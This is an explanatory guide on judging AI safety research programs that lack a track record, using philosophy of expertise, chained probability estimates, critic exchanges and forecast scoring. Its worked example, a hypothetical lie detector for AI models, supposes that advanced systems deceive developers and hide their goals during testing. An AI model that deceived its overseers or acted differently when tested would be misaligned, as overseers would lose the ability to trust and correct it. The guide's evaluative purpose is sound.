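# How to Evaluate an AI Safety Research Program That Has No Track Record

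## Why these programs are hard to judge

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A large part of it, alignment research, concerns how to build systems that do what people want. Safety researchers organise their work into research programs, or agendas, which are sustained lines of work with a shared problem, a shared method and a reason for expecting the method to help. One program may examine the internal workings of existing language models while another proves theorems about idealised reasoners, and the leaders of one often doubt that the other will contribute anything.

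A funder with one grant to make, or a newcomer with one year to spend, has to choose between two programs whose leaders are both intelligent and well informed, and are each convinced that the other's work will not help. The funder and the newcomer are novices in the sense that they can't settle the technical question from their own knowledge, even if they are fine lawyers or experienced programmers. Neither can put off the decision for long. A funder who waits for certainty, for example, funds nobody in the meantime.

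### The missing track record

In most fields, an outsider would look at a program's track record, meaning past results whose correctness the evaluator can now check. A bridge engineer has a track record because anyone can see which bridges are standing. A list of publications is weaker evidence, because it shows that a group has produced papers that reviewers thought worth publishing, but not whether the papers' answers were right.

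AI safety programs often have publications but no track record, most obviously because the systems they aim to make safe do not yet exist. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, wrote in its 2026 notice *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that superintelligence might arrive within the next few years and that developers are building it very fast. A program that hopes to make superintelligence safe cannot point to past results on such a system.

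Waiting does not fully solve this problem, because success may look like nothing happening, and the absence of a disaster can be weak evidence that a program worked. Suppose a decade without disaster had a 99% chance if the program's methods worked, and a 95% chance if they did nothing, because the danger was small or somebody else dealt with it. A person who began at even odds that the methods worked would, after a decade without disaster, be only about 51% confident that they did.

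A result can also be correct but irrelevant. A team may show that a training method makes today's models more honest, but the method may no longer apply if developers change how they build models. A theorem about a perfect reasoner stays true even if no machine ever resembles one. A funder who has confirmed that a result is correct therefore still has to judge whether it will help make AI safer.

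These problems all stem from a shortage of feedback loops, the processes that show researchers soon and clearly whether their work is succeeding. Companies that build AI have good ones, because they can see whether a model scores higher on a test or whether customers pay for it. Resolution counts these tighter loops among the developers' advantages over safety researchers. Without correction, sincere and hard-working researchers can be wrong for years, and an evaluator won't be able to tell from their manner.

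### Can a novice choose between experts?

Philosophers have studied this problem for some time, mostly with doctors and physicists in mind. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind an expert's belief, could not do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. He argued that this person can still rationally believe the expert, because having good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for a belief is itself a good reason to hold it. He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a rational layperson will usually defer, since people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient who asks the right questions may catch an obvious quack, but confirming that a doctor is incompetent generally requires knowing what doctors know.

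Deferring to experts works fairly well while they agree. Hardwig granted that when they disagree, a layperson has no method for deciding between them and must either suspend belief or reach one on "some admittedly nonrational basis". Funders are in the same position. A layperson who could rank the experts could defer to the best of them, though Hardwig expected even the best to disagree sometimes.

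Hardwig defined experts by their sustained inquiry, and he held that their views are more likely to be right than a layperson's when sustained inquiry is an effective way to answer the question. AI safety may not meet that condition. A funder evaluating a program with poor feedback loops is partly trying to find out whether inquiry is effective there.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) deals with cases where experts disagree. Goldman read Hardwig as saying that a layperson's trust in experts is blind (Hardwig uses the word in a later paper, at first softened to "at least partially blind"). Goldman replied that this overlooks the reasons a novice may have for thinking one expert's grounds are better than a rival's, even though the novice usually lacks the experts' own reasons for their conclusions. He gave the example of a driver resting in a parked car, eyes closed, while someone nearby calls out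 the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has no reason to doubt the descriptions until he looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He then rightly stops believing them, though he has learned nothing about the cars.

Goldman asked only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another, and a grant decision seldom requires more than that. He listed five places the novice might look: the rival experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise by "meta-experts" (in which he included degrees and other credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records. Each may supply an indicator, meaning an observable sign that is more likely if a program is good than if it is not. In AI safety, some of these sources are much weaker than others.

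Program leaders publish their arguments at length, and many are free to read, but funders outside the field often cannot judge the claims in them. Goldman called a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary that the novice has not learned, but AI safety has many that a novice can understand and still cannot assess. For example, "A sufficiently capable system would hide its goals during testing" is plain English, and a funder who understands it easily may wrongly assume that they can also judge whether it is true.

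Programs may also have endorsements from other experts, but these are hard to weigh. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A novice cannot assume this in a small field, where colleagues train one another and read the same essays. Goldman also observed that experts are rarely near-unanimous. Far more often they are divided, and then the reliability and independence of each camp matter more than its size.

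Appraisals by meta-experts have a related weakness. In Goldman's account, credentials certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the propositions that the certifiers consider fundamental. Two rival safety programs may disagree about which methods and propositions are fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence of skill in machine learning, but much weaker evidence about whether machine learning experiments are the right way to prepare for systems that do not exist. Similarly, a rating from a senior figure in one camp partly reflects that camp's views.

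Interests and biases are the easiest of the five for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This evidence helps a novice choose between rivals only when their interests or biases differ. Both program leaders get their salaries and reputations from their programs, but if only one works for a company that sells the systems under study, that difference deserves some weight. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to outsiders when money is at stake, because a novice is unlikely to notice it.

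The remaining source of evidence is track records, which Goldman thought might be the best. He argued that novices can check experts' past answers even in an esoteric field, because a statement that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 is a question for astronomers now, but on that day anyone there will be able to answer it. Similarly, a person who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell that it runs again. A series of such successes on questions with many possible answers is hard to attribute to luck. Novices can then extend their trust from the experts they have verified to the people those experts train or vouch for.

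Few people in AI safety have a track record that an outsider could check. This makes endorsements and credentials weaker evidence too. They would carry more weight if they could be traced, even indirectly, to someone with such a record.

In *Experts*, a later work, Grundmann went through a similar list and was harsher about most of it. He argued that track records help only in some predictive fields, and even there scientists often confirm predictions in laboratories, with results that outsiders cannot interpret. A quack may debate as well as a real expert. Reputation reflects past achievement, and peer reviewers accept papers for being important and well argued, though such papers can still be false. Agreement among experts is a good sign of truth, but a layperson must already know who the experts are to use it. Grundmann's solution is to trust science as an institution. If it trains its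 members, rewards rigour and stays open to competition and dissent, then membership indicates a minimum of expertise, and consensus among members indicates the best available view. This would help a funder dismiss a crank, but not choose between two competent scientists who disagree on a question that has no consensus.

### Is AI safety a cognitive island?

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls the extreme case a cognitive island, a domain in which only experts can recognise experts. This happens when non-experts have no test for expertise in the domain and the domain has no link to another where they do have one.

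Most practical skills fail the first condition because outsiders can test them directly. Anyone can see whether a person who claims to throw axes can hit a target. Aeronautical engineering also fails it, though less directly, because a layperson who can't follow the calculations can still see that planes rarely crash. Nguyen called such domains obvious, and he called a domain subtle if outsiders have no such test. Number theory is one of his candidates for a subtle domain, since without training he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated nonsense. A subtle domain is still not an island if it is linked to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works.

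Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on an island. Nguyen's example is Michael Cholbi's argument about moral expertise, which says that people who need an expert cannot recognise one, while people who can recognise one don't need help. Nguyen replied that nearly everybody falls between complete novice and complete expert. These partial experts want advice and have some means of judging it. A partial expert may notice that a friend reaches in moments conclusions that took her a month. She may also have an adviser who keeps producing arguments that she had not thought of and that, on reflection, she finds better than her own. The adviser's arguments give her grounds for ranking the adviser above herself, even though she used only her own judgment to assess them.

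In a field where it takes expertise to recognize experts, which Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a complete novice still can't tell whom to trust. Someone with partial expertise can choose experts, but they will tend to extend her own judgment, including its errors. In bad cases the errors reinforce themselves, creating what Nguyen called a runaway echo chamber. People who start from different views will also pick different experts, so such a field cannot have a credential that everyone accepts. If AI safety were a cognitive island, two funders with opposite hunches could each consult the best people they knew and end up disagreeing more.

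How hard a program is to judge depends on how its claims can be checked. Some claims can be tested by experiment and some by formal proof. The rest depend on conceptual judgment, where people reach a view through thought and argument, and no later result shows whether they were right. The distinction depends on which tests are available, not on how abstract or difficult the thinking is. Real programs differ in how much they rely on conceptual judgment.

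A program that studies existing models might claim to have found the internal features that lead a language model to give false answers. Its researchers can test this by suppressing those features and seeing whether the false answers stop, including on questions they didn't use in the search. An outsider may not follow the method but can understand the test, and machine learning engineers, whose products visibly work, can say whether the researchers ran it properly. As with particle physics, outsiders can't easily judge the work directly, but it is closely tied to a field whose success they can see.

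Agent foundations is mathematical research, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on how an ideal reasoning agent should work, including how it should reason about itself. Mathematicians and proof-checking software can verify its proofs. Resolution claims that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than empirical work that tries to improve a metric. That may well be right for the theorems, but a theorem starts from definitions, and no proof can establish that a definition of "agent" or "goal" captures what will matter in a real machine.

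The hardest programs to judge are those that work out how an AI catastrophe might unfold, or which overall plan would prevent one. Their central claims concern events that have not happened, and no experiment available today would settle them. Other specialists may be able to tell whether the researchers are careful, but an outsider has very little evidence to go on. These programs come closest to meeting both of Nguyen's conditions.

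A program's position on the scale can change. In 2018, researchers proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They supported the idea mainly with argument, because the models of the day could not hold a serious debate. Researchers now run experiments on it. A program that looks untestable may therefore just be too early to test, and a funder can reasonably ask its leaders what would have to exist before they could test it.

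AI safety as a whole fits Nguyen's description of a cognitive swamp better than his description of an island. A cognitive swamp is a domain whose tests and links to other fields exist but are hard to use. His example was high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could have checked in principle but in practice did not. Outsiders can use AI safety's links to machine learning and mathematics to check whether researchers are competent and their results correct, but not whether the work is relevant. Even the most experimental program depends on at least one conceptual claim, that what it learns from present systems will still hold for later ones.

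### Two kinds of novice

Unlike a newcomer, a funder has money to pay for other people's expertise. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship listing from the AI safety training program MATS, the technical safety team at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, and its fellows help lead investigations of possible grants. A funder of that size can pay specialists to read a program's papers. If two leaders seem about equally credible, it can support both, so it can suspend judgment, as Hardwig recommended, and still act. But its staff usually have too many programs to cover to learn each one from the inside. A donor with a single grant has fewer of these advantages but can still ask a knowledgeable friend to read a proposal.

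The newcomer has almost no money to spend on the question but can study. Goldman deliberately left this possibility out, assuming that time, cost or ability would keep his novices from becoming experts before they had to decide. That assumption is only half true for a newcomer, because a year of serious work can produce a partial expert, though not an authority, and Nguyen found that partial experts are able to rank others. But a newcomer who divides one career among ten programs, as a funder might divide its budget, will probably not become good at any of them. The learning also tends to happen inside one program, among people who believe in it, so the newcomer grows fond of the program while learning to judge it.

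Both readers can order their work by how expensive each step is and which steps depend on others. The program's own argument comes first, because it is usually free to read and without it nobody can say what would count as progress. Predictions come next, because a dated prediction turns an esoteric claim into one that a novice can check later, which partly substitutes for a track record. Endorsements follow, and they deserve more weight when the endorsers are more independent of one another. After that comes uptake, meaning whether other researchers cite, build on, replicate, use or drop the work. A funder who is still undecided and has enough money at stake can then commission expert reviews, which are slow and expensive but more useful once the earlier steps have narrowed the questions. The commitment of money or time comes last, in proportion to what the evidence supports, and it can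 start small if the evaluator would learn something from a small commitment.

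## Test the program's own argument

Most research programs have a document explaining why their work matters, such as a research agenda, a grant proposal or a long blog post. Its writers want to persuade, and they may leave out claims that all their colleagues already accept. An evaluator can begin by rewriting the case as a short list of claims that must all be true for the program to make AI safer in the way its leaders expect. Five claims fit most programs: the problem is real, solving it would help with the AI systems that developers are likely to build, the method can solve it, this team can carry it out, and someone will use the result in time.

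### A chain with numbers

For example, a program might be building a lie detector for AI models. Its researchers train a small piece of software to read the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and to flag answers that the model itself treats as false. A funder reads the proposal and writes down an estimate for each link in the program's argument, and when anyone could check it.

| Link | The claim in this case | Estimate | When anyone could check it |
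|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is real | Advanced AI systems will deceive their developers in ways that ordinary testing misses | 0.7 | Perhaps never |
| Solving it would help | A detector of this kind will still work on the systems that developers build next | 0.5 | Later |
| The method can solve it | Internal activity differs reliably between a lie and an honest mistake | 0.3 | Now, on present models |
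| The team can carry it out | These researchers can build the detector with the money they are asking for | 0.6 | Now |
| Someone will use it in time | A leading developer will run the detector before releasing such a system | 0.5 | Later |

The top row reads "perhaps never" because developers may take precautions, and if no serious deception then appears, nobody will know whether it would have appeared without them.

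Each estimate should assume that the links above it hold. The 0.5 in the bottom row is the chance that a developer would use a detector that works, which is higher than the chance that it would use whatever the team happens to produce. With the links labelled A to E, the rule is

P(A and B and C and D and E) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and so on for D and E.

For the lie detector, 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0315, or about 3%.

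A 3% chance of removing a serious danger may be worth a lot of money, so the figure is no reason to reject the program. It also leaves out the value of any partial success. It is mainly useful for showing the funder which parts of the program's argument to examine.

Suppose the funder would support the program at 5% or more. Certainty that the problem is real would raise the total only to 4.5%, and finding that it is imaginary would reduce the total to zero. Neither result would lead to a grant, so investigating that link alone is a waste of time here. Certainty that the method works would raise the total to 10.5%. Certainty that either link marked "later" holds would raise it to 6.3%, but nobody can establish that yet. The team's ability is easy to check, and a perfect report would raise the total to just over 5%. The method is the best place to start because its estimate is low and researchers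 can test it on present models.

An imperfect test may be enough. Suppose the funder asks for a small experiment that the detector would pass 80% of the time if the method can work and 30% of the time if it can't. A pass would raise the estimate for the method from 0.3 to 0.53 and the total to 5.6%, which is above the funder's threshold. A failure would lower the total to 1.1%.

Some programs have chains whose weakest links are all marked "perhaps never". These programs may still be right, but this kind of investigation won't help the funder much, and the funder will have to rely on other people's judgment.

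### Why the total may come out too low

Many people in AI safety distrust this kind of multiplication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of the six. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

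Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes, and he thought the most important one involved links that depend on one another. People may know that each estimate should assume the earlier links hold, but they struggle to revise their beliefs enough in response to a success they have only imagined. To see how much this can matter for the lie detector, suppose the funder's doubts about all five links come partly from doubting that the program's leader correctly understands how advanced models will work, and that the funder gives the leader a 50% chance of being right about this.

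| Link | If the leader's picture is right | If it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is real | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Solving it would help | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The method can solve it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The team can carry it out | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Someone will use it in time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All five together | 23% | 0.08% | 12% |

The averages are the funder's original estimates, and multiplying them gives 3%. The correct total is the average of 23% and 0.08%, or about 12%. The funder mistakenly treated the links as independent. If the first two links hold, the chance that the leader's picture is right rises from 50% to 88%, so the funder should have raised the estimate for the method from 0.3 to about 0.45 before multiplying.

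The second mistake Yudkowsky describes is forgetting that several routes may lead to the same outcome. The lie detector might fail as a lie detector and still give another group the tool it needs. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog made this mistake when reviewing a book that argued superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The blogger listed five points at which humanity might escape, put the chances of escape at 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and arrived at a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected that this chain leaves out people deliberately misusing an AI that does what they want. The blogger had considered misuse separately and given it an 8% chance, about three times the figure for the chain.

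The remaining mistake is a reluctance to use extreme numbers. An estimate of 0.98 feels overconfident, so people write 0.8, and ten links at 0.8 multiply to 11%. Harms gave an example in which the same reluctance raises the final estimate instead of lowering it. Giving humanity a seemingly generous 99% chance of surviving AI in each year of the next century implies a 63% chance that it doesn't survive the century.

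Others have defended the method. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. He granted in his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse it. In the comments on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, someone who had taken part in a large forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky's evidence was also limited to one failed forecast and the estimate that Kaufman defended.

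Leaving an argument whole is risky too, because it can hide how many separate things have to be true, as Joe Carlsmith said in answering comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Evaluators can also make the opposite error, described in the post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If a program's leader lists ten independent ways the work might pay off and gives each a 5% chance, the implied chance that at least one will is about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%.

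The multiplication rule is correct, and the trouble is in the numbers people feed into it. An evaluator can correct for this in a few ways:

- Fill in the chain from the top, and before each new estimate, write a sentence on what the world would be like if all the earlier links had held. If deception is real and detectors carry over to new systems, for instance, developers will probably want one.
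- Merge links that share a doubt. Carlsmith added an appendix that restated his argument with fewer premises, and in both a positive and a negative form. For the lie detector, the funder could ask only whether the leader's picture is right and, if so, whether the project will succeed.
- Write down a direct guess for the whole before multiplying. If the guess is 15% and the chain gives 3%, one of them is wrong, and looking for the reason usually turns up a shared doubt or a missing route.
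- Add another route only if someone can name it and write out its own chain.

It also helps to use the same five links for every program, because otherwise a team that candidly lists nine things that could go wrong will look worse than a team that lists four. With the same links, an evaluator whose estimates tend to be too low will underestimate every program, which will distort the ranking less than the totals. A funder should still not give much weight to the difference between 3% and 5%.

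### Read the exchange with critics

The chain shows where an outsider thinks the case is weak. The program's critics may know better, so the next step is to find out what they have written and how the program answered.

Goldman distinguished two ways an expert's argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the novice has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice can't do this, but infers from the way the experts argue that one of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

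Suppose a second program hopes to build AI out of mathematical components whose behaviour its researchers can prove in advance. Its leader publishes a criticism of the lie detector. She writes that the detector team trains its software on lies it told a model to tell, and that a model that lies for its own reasons may look quite different inside. The team replies that it had the same worry, so it tested the software on models that had learned to bluff at a card game without being told to lie. The detector caught two-thirds of the bluffs, and the team describes the ones it missed. The team then asks how the second program's results will ever be used, since developers train enormous neural networks and the proofs apply to a kind of system that nobody is building. The leader answers that safety should not depend on what is commercially convenient. When the team asks again, she says that her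 critics have not understood the mathematics.

A funder reading this can't tell whether two-thirds is a good result, or whether bluffing at cards has much to do with the kind of deception that matters. The funder can easily check one premise, that developers train neural networks, and it gives some direct reason to doubt the second link in the proof program's chain. The rest of the funder's evidence is indirect. The detector team answered the objection it received, and the leader of the proof program did not.

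Goldman called this kind of advantage dialectical superiority. In his example, one expert offers an apparent rebuttal whenever her rival presents evidence, but the rival never rebuts her evidence. He meant that the best explanation of this pattern may be that she has more information about the question or better methods for using it, not that she is the better debater. This was part of his answer to Hardwig.

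The funder infers expertise from performance in an exchange, then infers from that expertise that the conclusion is true, and either inference can fail. The leader of the proof program may have a good answer but explain it badly, or she may have lost patience after answering the same question so often. The detector team may know far more about detectors and still be wrong about which approach will matter in ten years. The exchange is therefore only weak evidence. If the better of two programs came out ahead in three out of five such exchanges on average, a funder who started at even odds should, after seeing one exchange, be 60% confident that the winner is the better program.

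The funder can go through the objections one at a time and note whether the program answered each one, conceded it, ignored it or replied to something else. Objections to the weakest link in the chain deserve the most attention. A concession is a good sign if the program then changed its plans. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that laypeople with internet access can assess climate science in a similar way. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) summarises her argument that laypeople can find out that climate change deniers avoid peer review and are irrational in dialogue, which for Anderson includes repeating claims after others have refuted them, without answering the refutation.

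Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo argue that philosophers who follow Goldman have assumed novices are competent and unbiased, but that real people more readily accept messages that fit what they already believe. A funder who likes experiments will probably find the detector team's reply more satisfying than a funder who trained as a mathematician will. One remedy is to ask a colleague with the opposite hunch to mark the same exchange. If the two sets of marks disagree, the funder has learned very little from the exchange.

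The closest evidence on how well novices do comes from the courts, where judges and jurors regularly hear experts contradict each other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, judges, attorneys and juries are poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence, and cross-examination or an opposing expert only sometimes helps jurors see flaws in research. Funders have some advantages over jurors, since they can reread the exchange, look things up and question both sides themselves, but it would be rash to assume that they do much better.

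### Questions to put to a program

Published exchanges often leave out what an evaluator most wants to know, and many young programs have no published critics. A funder considering a grant, or a newcomer considering a job, can usually talk to someone senior for half an hour. These questions suit almost any program, and someone without technical knowledge can learn something from the answers.

- *What result would make you stop?* A useful answer describes something that could happen within a year or two, such as the detector doing no better than chance on lies that nobody told the model to tell. "If we became convinced it was hopeless" is not useful. A funder can later write a good answer into the terms of a grant.
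- *Who is your best critic, and what did you reply?* Someone who has thought hard about the weaknesses of a program can normally name a person and state the objection in a form the person would accept. The evaluator can then write to the critic and ask whether the program described the objection fairly and whether the reply answers it.
- *What would a partial success look like?* The chain counts everything short of full success as zero. A detector that works on only one developer's models might still be valuable to that developer, while half of a proof may be worth nothing.
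- *Which step in your case do you trust least?* The answer can be compared with the evaluator's own chain. If the leader names a link that the evaluator had at 0.9, one of them has misunderstood something.
- *What have you tried that didn't work?* A team that has been working for three years and has no answer has either been extraordinarily lucky or isn't keeping track.
- *What do you believe that the leaders of the rival program would deny?* Rivals often agree on more than their public arguments suggest. If the two disagree only about whether developers will go on building neural networks, the evaluator can concentrate on that.

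If funders always ask these questions, programs will prepare for them and their answers will become less informative. The question about critics should be affected least, because it gives the evaluator someone else to ask.

### Does a clear explanation mean a good program?

Clarity and openness are weak indicators of a program's quality. People who can explain their work clearly often understand it well, but judging programs by these traits can favour the wrong ones.

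People can practise fluency. Goldman said that quick, smooth replies may be a sign that an expert has already thought about the objections, but he called such signs far more tenuous than the content of the exchange, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanor is an especially poor guide for novices judging experts where people pay well for a convincing one. Goldman's examples are ancient Greece in the time of the sophists and legal systems in which each side hires its own experts. Research funding has some of the same features, since a program that presents itself well may receive millions of dollars. Reading written exchanges removes the effect of a confident voice, but a program can now use a language model to draft a polished reply to every objection.

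A harder problem is that some good reasons can't be explained to outsiders. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency lead people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts who have to justify their work to non-experts may come to do only what non-experts can understand, and stop using the judgment that made them worth consulting. His example is Charity Navigator, which for much of its existence rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead. Donors found this measure easy to understand, and charities competed for better ratings by cutting their internal costs until they had too few staff to do their work well.

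AI safety funders could do the same kind of harm. Suppose an experienced researcher suspects that a line of work is promising because it resembles two earlier successes, but she can't quite describe how. A funder who supports only what a layperson can follow will teach her to propose something else, perhaps a new benchmark. Nguyen still thinks experts need some oversight, because secrecy also allows bias and corruption. He distinguishes transparency to the public from transparency to other experts, and the second kind does less harm. A program that can't explain its reasons to a funder should at least be willing to explain them to a specialist the funder trusts.

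Clarity also depends on the problem. A team that measures how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice can explain its work in a paragraph, but a team trying to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal needs more than that. MIRI has struggled to explain its reasons to outsiders. If funders reward clarity for its own sake, they will move money towards problems that are already well understood, which may be the ones that need it least. It is fairer to compare programs working on similar problems. Even a team with an obscure problem should be able to say plainly what it tried last year and what it gave up on.

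A clear argument can also mislead readers by making them feel more capable than they are. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen describes a patient who learns a shoulder exercise from a physical therapist, finds that it helps, and teaches it to friends. The patient doesn't know that the exercise is useless for stiffness caused by a car accident, or that it makes one rare nerve condition worse. Nguyen says that transparency between fields can give outsiders an "illusion of control", because they learn a good argument without the exceptions an expert would recognise. A funder who has followed the case for lie detectors may apply it to a program where one of those exceptions holds.

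Some programs publish nothing because they fear their results would help others build dangerous systems, or because they belong to a company with secrets to protect. If good and bad programs are equally likely to have such reasons, secrecy is not evidence against a program. But it leaves the evaluator with no argument to test, and the program shouldn't get credit for what it might be hiding. Its leaders can still answer most of the questions above without revealing results.

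### Should a novice be judging this at all?

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) makes the most thorough case against all of this. Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones, but denies that novices can apply them well enough to settle a dispute when they don't already know whom to trust.

Levy's argument begins with epistemic trespassing, the philosophers' term for an expert in one field passing judgment on a question in another. A virologist who decides for herself whether lockdowns did more good than harm is trespassing, and others should discount her opinion if economists disagree. Levy reasons that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, novices must be at least as unreliable. A novice who chooses between two disputing experts is passing judgment in a field where he has no expertise,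 so learning that a belief was formed this way is a reason to distrust it.

Levy then argues that each criterion requires the expertise it was supposed to replace. Dialectical superiority, he says, picks out people who know the subject and argue smoothly, which includes paid advocates. In public disputes such as the one over climate change, he expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A novice also has little hope of settling an honest dispute that the experts in a field can't settle among themselves. In Levy's view, people really use the criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, they trust people with degrees from a university because they already trust the university. People who start by trusting the wrong sources and apply the criteria carefully will therefore end up trusting more of the wrong people.

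Funders, especially successful ones, are at real risk of this. Someone who has built a software company may feel entitled to an opinion on whether lie detectors will work, which is the kind of trespassing Levy has in mind.

The best reply starts from what Levy concedes. He says the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, reminders to check them are sometimes useful, and extending trust adds some value. He also notes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, since the person choosing can build on whatever the rivals agree about. Much of what this section recommends stays within those limits. For example, an evaluator can ask a critic whether a program described her objection fairly without deciding whether the objection is right.

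Trust can also start with something that visibly works, such as the reactors that give outsiders a reason to trust particle physics. Nguyen adds that outsiders can withdraw their trust from a body of theory if the fields that depend on it begin to fail their own visible tests. People who reason this way are still extending trust, as Levy says, but they start from a result that people with very different loyalties can see for themselves. This approach works for the parts of AI safety that are close to engineering, and much less well for the parts that rest on conceptual judgment.

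Finally, Levy asks whether novices can tell good experts from bad ones reliably enough to justify their trust, while a funder has to choose under uncertainty. A method that picks the better program 55% of the time would be a poor basis for a confident belief, but it would be worth having over a hundred grants. However, as Levy could point out, nobody has shown that the method reaches even 55%, and the evidence from the courts gives little reassurance that it does.

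Levy's argument is strongest against using an exchange of arguments to rank two serious programs, and much weaker against using it to screen out poor ones. A funder has reason to doubt a program that can't say what would make it stop, misdescribes its critics and has never changed its mind, whether or not lie detectors work. If both programs do well on all three counts, a novice should stay close to even odds and look for evidence that doesn't depend on how well anyone argues.

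## Use predictions where results are missing

A program whose main results are ten years away will still produce smaller ones before then. Its researchers will run an experiment next spring or try to prove a theorem, and they probably have some idea how it will go. If they write down their prediction before they start, an outsider can later compare it with what happened.

Most funders can't assess the claim "Our detector will carry over to other models." A more specific prediction is no easier to assess today, but can be easier to check later: "By 31 December, our detector will catch at least 80% of the lies in a test set that another laboratory built, while flagging fewer than 5% of honest answers." On 1 January, the funder only has to read two numbers. Similarly, in Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, anyone there can check the prediction on the day.

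Goldman did not expect this to help novices often, because he thought they could only occasionally find out rival experts' records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research a witness. His best examples also involved questions with many possible answers, but forecasts about AI usually answer yes-or-no questions, which people often get right by guessing, so an evaluator needs a lot of forecasts.

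Huang argues in *Track Records* that laypeople struggle to judge experts by their past beliefs because experts publish only a fraction of what they believe, and laypeople lack the knowledge to tell whether those beliefs were right. A public list of dated forecasts solves both problems for the questions on the list.

Huang's main result shows a risk of letting everyone see the records. She simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, updates on the result with some error, and predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rank each other but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. Following the best records made the community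 less accurate, and it made a scientist's reputation a much worse guide to their accuracy.

Some scientists had good early records through luck. Their colleagues copied them, and soon everyone believed nearly the same thing, so further tosses did little to distinguish the better scientists from the worse. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to each other. Having half of them choose their advisers at random helped less.

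AI safety is much more complicated than a coin, and Huang is cautious about applying the simulation to real science. But a funder can easily collect forecasts privately, before forecasters see each other's, and avoid moving money towards a program because its first three predictions came true.

### How to score a forecaster

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

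Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)² over all N questions

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Huang subtracts the error from 1, so in her paper higher is better.)

Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, and eight of them happen. One gave every event an 80% chance, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The other gave every event a 60% chance, so his score is (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.20.

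Ten events are weak evidence that she knows more, even though her score looks clearly better. We can measure the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is true. If each event really had an 80% chance, the probability of this particular run of results was 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If each had a 60% chance, it was 0.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 0.0027. The ratio is about 2.5, so someone who started at even odds should now be 71% confident that her forecasts were the better ones. If only seven of the events had happened, both scores would have been 0.22.

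With thirty events and the same success rate, the ratio would be about 16, which is enough to act on. This assumes the events are independent. If ten questions all depend on whether a company releases a certain model in March, together they provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A team that thinks an experiment has a 60% chance of working can expect a score of 0.24 if it says so, and a worse 0.33 if it says 90% to impress a funder.

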